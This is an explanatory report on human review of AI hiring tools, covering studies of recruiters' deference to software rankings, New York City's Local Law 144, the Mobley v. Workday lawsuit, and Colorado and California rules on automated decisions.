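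A low rate of agreement does not prove that a reviewer is independent. If software recommends the man in each of 1,000 pairs of equally qualified men and women, a recruiter who rejects 45% of its recommendations still picks 550 men and 450 women.

Human review reduced a gender gap at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that the company's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list, search the database themselves, or do both. They usually contacted 15 to 25 people per vacancy.

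Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. If the ratio is 0.71, software that picks 100 of every 10,000 men in the database picks 71 of every 10,000 women.

| Candidates | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, if nobody reviewed it | 0.710 |
| People recruiters contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| People they found by searching after they had seen the list | 0.876 |
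| Everyone they contacted for these vacancies | 0.854 |
| Everyone contacted for vacancies where recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |

The first four rows cover the same 37,070 vacancies, so differences between jobs cannot explain why the recruiters' choices were more balanced than the software's. The last row is harder to compare because recruiters chose when to skip the list and may have done so for particular kinds of jobs.

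The recruiters improved on the list by choosing from it, but did better still when they searched beyond it. Searching let them reach people the software had left out, which the recruiter with 50 of 1,000 applicants could not do. It also took work, as recruiters viewed an average of about 106 CVs per vacancy.

Search results hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so conscious effort to balance the list is probably not the whole explanation. Closer reading may have helped. The people recruiters contacted were more balanced than those they only clicked on, who were more balanced than those they only viewed.

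The ratio compares candidates with everyone in the database, not with everyone qualified for a particular job. Few women train as electricians, so a low ratio for that job does not necessarily mean that anyone treated a qualified woman unfairly. Jobindex also does not know whom employers hired. Kaya works for the company, which has an interest in showing that its recruiters contribute something its software does not.

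### From hypothetical candidates to a recruiter's desk

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how readily recruiters defer to AI. A volunteer who picks a fictional usher will never have to work with him or explain the choice to a manager. A recruiter may also know the job well, phone a candidate with an unusual CV or learn over months where the software goes wrong. On vacancies where Jobindex recruiters used the list, the balance between men and women improved over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have needed time to learn the software's strengths and weaknesses.

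The Washington experiment did imitate the time pressure of real work. Participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate, which the researchers chose to match ordinary CV screening. But participants read only 20 CVs and knew that someone was studying their decisions. A recruiter on her two hundredth CV of the day may pay less attention. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be why the gender balance varied from month to month.

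The experiments may also understate AI's influence, because they give the reviewer a visible recommendation and the original CVs. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but they also used AI to define the qualifications for a job, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the recruiter has no recommendation to override and may not know that anything is missing.

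Many of these recruiters felt they had little choice about using AI because their managers wanted it, they needed to work faster, and applicants were using it too. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues warn that recruiters, especially junior ones, may lose the skills they need to check the software. The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, since the researchers approached 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed only 19 of them, plus three found in other ways.

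In a similar example from the study by Aka and colleagues, which used real jobs, an AI system interviewed applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and wrote a report with ratings of their skills. The report linked to the video and transcript, so recruiters could have checked the AI's judgement against what the applicant had said. They typically did not use the link and relied mostly on the ratings.

### Managers who overruled a job test

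The best-known field evidence on overrides in hiring comes from a study of ordinary job tests, not modern AI. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. According to a summary by the American economic research organisation NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group. The companies encouraged them to consider the result but let them decide.

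After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer on average. The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring someone from the middle group when an applicant from the highest group was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not because they know something it misses.

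The companies introduced the test gradually and did not assign managers to applicants at random, so some other difference between managers may explain part of the result. The data also came from the company that sold the test. Still, the finding is a serious reason to doubt that an experienced manager's judgement will improve on a score.

But the finding is about whether discretion helps the employer. When an employee leaves after four months, the employer has to recruit and train a replacement. The employee may have left for a better job, in which case the manager's exception served her well. Length of employment also doesn't measure whether rejected applicants got a fair chance.

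### Good review for whom?

Suppose a test gives low scores to people who live far from work, because they tend to leave sooner. Rents near the workplace are high, so most applicants from a poor minority live far away. A manager hires ten people and overrules the test for two of them, who live far away but can do the job as well as anyone. These two stay 20 months, and the other eight stay 24. The two higher-scoring applicants the manager passed over would also have stayed 24, so overruling the test lowers the average from 24 months to 23.2.

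The manager's two overrides were mistakes by the employer's measure, but they were corrections if the measure is whether minority applicants had an equal chance at jobs they could do. Researchers therefore have to decide whose interests count before they can call her overrides good or bad.

Researchers and employers often choose the employer's measure without discussing the choice. In a worked example of oversight in hiring, Gaube and colleagues list the time taken to fill a job and the later performance of the people hired as the outcomes, and list unfair discrimination separately as a risk. An employer that tracks the outcomes every month but considers the risk only after a complaint will learn far more about its own interests than about the applicants'.

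Aka and colleagues judged recruiters by the share of their shortlisted candidates who passed an interview with a hiring manager, who did not know which recruiters had seen the AI's report. The pass rate was 46% for people shortlisted with the report and 29% for those shortlisted without it. This clearly benefits the employer, and probably also good applicants with unimpressive CVs. But the pass rate doesn't account for the time applicants spent on the AI interview. Only 1,108 of the 4,323 people invited completed it, and together they spent between 550 and 740 hours on it, for four advertised positions.

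The two interests can also conflict directly. In the European Commission's experiment, human resources professionals earned more if the person they chose did well at adding numbers. The hiring model that used sex and nationality predicted this correctly in 91.3% of cases, and the one that ignored them did so in 84.5%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of people. If they are roughly right, a reviewer who cared only about performance would prefer the discriminatory model.

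The AI Act requires the overseer to protect applicants' fundamental rights, but it is not obvious how to tell whether she has done so. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that she should apply EU non-discrimination law, not the statistical definition of fairness that the provider built into the software. Courts have relied more on context than on statistics when applying that law. Without agreement on which decision is correct, it is also hard to prove that automation bias led a reviewer to the wrong one.

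Even an overseer who wants to protect applicants has to choose between them. When the manager in the example hires two people with long journeys, two applicants with higher scores lose those jobs, whereas a benefits reviewer can clear an innocent claimant without taking anything from another. A rule that lets reviewers depart from the software only in the affected person's favour therefore cannot work for a job offer. It could work for the shortlist if recruiters may add people but not remove them. The employer would pay for a few extra interviews, and the applicants already on the list would keep their interviews but face more competition for the job.

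## New York's hiring law and the Workday lawsuit

A recruiter who follows biased software does little to protect the applicants it ranks too low. Under some American rules, her involvement can even deprive them of legal protection, because an employer that can say a person decides may not be required to have the software audited for bias or to notify applicants. The "solely automated" test in EU law creates a similar problem. In New York City, software can strongly influence who gets an interview and still not be covered by the city's hiring law.

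### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" unless they do three things:

1. They have an independent auditor test the tool for bias at least once a year.
2. They publish a summary of the results on their website.
3. They tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use the tool and which characteristics it will assess.

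The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In an example from the city's rules, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) are selected, so the ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor also compares racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In the city's example of a "culture fit" score, 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

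Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum ratio. An employer could publish the 0.33 ratio and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although an applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability.

The law does not entitle applicants to a human reviewer. The employer's notice must let them request "an alternative selection process", but under the city's rules employers do not have to provide one.

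### How a recruiter takes software outside the law

Local Law 144 applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in 2023. The employer must use the tool's score, ranking or other simple output in one of three ways:

- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
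- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

An employer cannot avoid the law merely because a manager makes the final choice. The city states that software which screens CVs and schedules interviews needs an audit, even if a person later decides whom to hire. But if a recruiter also looks at the CVs during screening, the employer can reason as follows:

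1. The recruiter sees the CV as well as the score, so we do not rely on the score alone.
2. We have not told her to give the score the most weight.
3. She can overrule the software, and it cannot overrule her.
4. The law therefore does not apply, and we need no audit or notice.

The first three statements can all be true of a recruiter who usually follows the software's recommendations, as the volunteers in the University of Washington experiment did.

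Formal weights can also hide the software's influence. Suppose an employer averages a software score and a recruiter's rating, both out of 100, with equal weight. If the recruiter rates everyone between 70 and 80 while the software's scores range from 10 to 90, her rating can change an applicant's average by at most 5 points, and the software's score can change it by up to 40. The city's definition, read literally, does not cover this tool because the software's score does not have more weight than the recruiter's rating.

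Many hiring systems leave room for this argument. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design in which software reads the CVs, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final decision. The EU's AI Act still classes such a system as high-risk.

### What 391 employers published

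For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer may publish nothing because it uses no such software, because it has concluded that its recruiters make the decisions, or because it is ignoring its duties. Outsiders cannot tell which, since employers judge for themselves whether the law applies and need not publish their reasoning. An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to reread the law's definition and decide that it never needed an audit.

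Even published audits may not help applicants much. Consumer Reports was involved in the study, and its account, *New Research*, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to the website AI Audits USA. A statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) explains that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports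 that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Fines could make the law worth obeying if the city caught more violations. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately. Using an unaudited tool for 100 days could cost up to 500 + 99 × 1,500 = $149,000. But an inspector would have to establish how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, and the employer holds that evidence, as Uber did in Amsterdam. The inspector's job would be easier if employers that claim the exemption had to publish the tool's name and their reason for claiming the exemption.

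### Derek Mobley's rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. Employers use Workday's platform to collect job applications, and some also use its AI features to assess them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday. He says he met the requirements but got none of the jobs. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same job as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

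The time of the email mattered because Mobley had little other evidence of how the employers had decided. Judge Rita Lin thought it plausible that software had rejected him, because the email arrived in the middle of the night. But an automatic rejection can also come from a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence, so the time alone doesn't show whether Workday's AI made the decision. Mobley would not have had this evidence if Unum had waited until nine in the morning to send the email.

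He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and that some employers used personality tests on which people with depression tend to do worse. Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its technology looks only at qualifications and makes no hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

### When a provider acts for the employer

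The federal laws Mobley relied on apply mainly to employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024 Judge Lin allowed the case to continue because these laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers hand over one of their traditional tasks, such as rejecting applicants, the company that performs it can be liable for discrimination. She saw no reason to treat a company that uses software for the task differently from one that uses staff.

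Most software companies would not be agents under this reasoning. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has played no part in that decision. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommend some applicants and reject others.

Judge Lin also described a hypothetical provider that deliberately builds a tool to leave out graduates of historically Black colleges and does not tell the employers who use it. The employers would not be discriminating intentionally, because they would not know. If the law did not reach the provider either, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Even a careful recruiter could not close this gap, because the recruiter would never see the people the tool had left out.

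The District Court dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. It let him continue with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that Workday is an agent or that its software discriminates.

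### Does it matter that a recruiter could ignore the score?

In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily approved a collective action on age discrimination, a type of lawsuit that people in a similar position can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) opens it to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

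Workday replied that it makes no recommendations, so nobody fitted this description. Employers can switch its AI features on or off, and use or ignore the results. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match with a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday seemed to argue that this rating is not a recommendation if the employer still has to take part in the rejection.

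The judge disagreed. Mobley claimed that the AI took part in decisions, which it could do without rejecting anyone by itself, so a person rated "low" could qualify. She also did not think the case depended on how much weight each employer gave the ratings. The alleged harm was that older applicants had to compete on unequal terms, which could happen even if a recruiter made the final choice.

Under New York City's definition, by contrast, the employer may not need an audit if the score has no more weight than any other criterion. Suppose a recruiter first reads 100 applications rated "strong" and then has time for only ten rated "low". She gives everyone she reads a fair chance, but the rating has still made low-rated applicants less likely to be read. Judge Lin's approach can take this into account, though Mobley would have to prove that the ratings disadvantage older people.

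Preliminary approval had a low standard, and its only direct consequence was that people could receive notice of the lawsuit. The judge would decide after the exchange of evidence whether their cases were similar enough to stay together.

### The case in December 2026

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In June 2026 Judge Lin also allowed claims under California law, including for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities or illnesses based on indirect signs such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants for procedural reasons.

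The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups in a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the existing collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

| | What the plaintiffs allege | What Workday argues | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
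| Workday's role | It acts as the employers' agent | It is a vendor and made none of the decisions | The allegation is plausible enough to proceed |
| The effect of its AI | It disadvantages applicants by race, sex, age and disability | Its tools assess only job qualifications | Nothing yet on whether this is true |
| The age collective | Older applicants faced the same AI system | Most have no evidence that AI assessed them | Preliminary approval in 2025; Workday wants it withdrawn |
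| The proposed classes | Applicants can sue together | Their cases differ by employer and job | Not yet decided |

Workday says it is not responsible for the hiring decisions because human recruiters made them. It also says that because a different recruiter decided each case, a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. If the second argument succeeds, more than 15,000 people would have to sue separately or give up. Few would pay a lawyer and a statistician over one job they might not have got anyway, so the recruiters' involvement could end most of the claims without any finding that recruiters protected anyone.

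Workday's argument still has some force. Bot Mutiny reports that the challenged features come from two companies, were trained on different data and work only if an employer enables them. If no AI assessed an applicant, that applicant has no claim about its effects. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it. Without that analysis, the plaintiffs will struggle to prove that the software disadvantages older people.

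Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This point is weaker because most applications fail anyway. If employers without the feature interview 2 of every 100 older applicants and employers with it interview 1, the feature has halved their chances, but almost everyone in both groups still reports rejection or silence.

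Workday has tested its tools for bias and may therefore have better evidence than its opponents. According to Law360, a judge ruled in 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the test data, so Workday does not have to hand it over. Privilege lets a company get frank legal advice, but here it also keeps the results from the people the tools assessed. A published audit of the kind New York City requires would give applicants at least some figures without a lawsuit.

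### Colorado's right to ask for a person

Under a new Colorado law, rejected job applicants should be able to request human review from 1 January 2027, even if a recruiter took part in the first decision. The state passed a broader AI law in 2024 and postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Legislators replaced that law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the new one.

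Colorado's new law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, such as whom to hire. An employer that rejects an applicant must explain the software's role within 30 days. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the applicant can also ask for her data, correct factual errors and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

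The state's Attorney General published draft rules in August 2026 on what counts as material influence and meaningful review. Under the draft, the review must be independent and the reviewer must have authority to override an adverse outcome, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). The EU's AI Act does not require such independence. The Attorney General must adopt final rules by 1 January.

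Employers have to provide human review only where it is commercially reasonable, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The privacy organisation EPIC objects that the law exempts many industries and does not let individuals sue, so an applicant whose employer refuses a review depends on the Attorney General. The new law also drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Applicants therefore have to find more of the problems themselves, although a single rejection can hardly reveal that software favours one group.

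Timing may also make the review less useful. If the explanation arrives after 30 days, the employer may already have filled the job. A reviewer who finds that the software misread the applicant's qualifications might then be able to consider her only for the next vacancy.

Colorado's law voids contract clauses that would make someone else cover a company's liability for its own discriminatory use of these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A provider and an employer may still blame each other in court.

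### California's conditions for human involvement

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for important decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

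1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision.
2. She analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision.

A clerk who only clicks "confirm" does not meet these conditions, so the employer is not exempt. A trained recruiter who reads the CV and has full authority probably meets them, even if they usually defer to the ranking. In that case, these rules do not entitle the applicant to a notice, an explanation or a chance to opt out.

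If the rules do apply, a business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In hiring, it can refuse without offering an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

California's separate rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, also cover software that only helps a person decide. An employer therefore cannot avoid them by arguing that a recruiter made the final decision, but the rules do not entitle an applicant to a human reviewer.

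| Rules | Effect of a recruiter who really decides | What a rejected applicant can request |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No audit or notice if the software's output has no more weight than other factors | An alternative process, which the employer can refuse |
| Colorado, from 2027 | None, if the software materially influenced her | An explanation, correction of data and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
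| California privacy rules | The rules do not apply | Human appeal only if the rules apply and the employer offers it |
| California employment discrimination rules | None | No right to human review, but she can bring a discrimination claim |

### Would broader rules burden harmless tools?

Employers can reasonably object to laws that cover every decision made with the help of software. A recruiter may use a spell-checker, a calendar and a search box before she rejects someone. Auditing all of them would cost money without giving applicants useful information. Technology companies also warned that Colorado's 2024 law would drive businesses out of the state, according to *Colorado Act Legislation*, an article by the law firm Taft.

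Lawmakers can exempt harmless tools without exempting every tool used alongside a human. Local Law 144 excludes junk-email filters, calculators and spreadsheets, and Colorado has a similar list. These exemptions depend mainly on what the tool does. An exemption based on the recruiter's role is much less precise, because it can cover both a spell-checker and a ranking that determines which 50 of 1,000 applications the recruiter opens.

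A more useful test is whether a different output would change who gets considered. Reversing the ranking would give a recruiter an almost entirely different set of people to read, while correcting the spelling in her notes would rarely change whom she considers. Colorado's "materially influences" standard could work this way, depending on the final rules. However, the state exempts tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, according to the law firm Proskauer. That could exempt AI summaries of interviews, even if they leave out an applicant's best answer.

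The cost also depends on the duty. Several employers can share one bias audit under New York City's rules, so an audit may cost little per applicant. Individual review costs more. If 1% of the 34,493 applicants for the software engineering job in Aka and colleagues' study asked for a review, and each review took 20 minutes, the employer would need about 115 hours for one vacancy. It might reasonably refuse to do that for every job, but it would have less reason to refuse an audit or a check of a random sample of rejected applications, either of which could also reveal a skewed ranking.

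Heavy duties could also lead employers to abandon software that helps some applicants, perhaps including the AI interviews in Aka and colleagues' study. Recruiters working without software can be biased too, and Local Law 144 does not require audits of them. This is a good reason to keep compliance costs low and to compare software with the recruiters it would replace, but it does not justify exempting influential software just because a recruiter also reads the CV.
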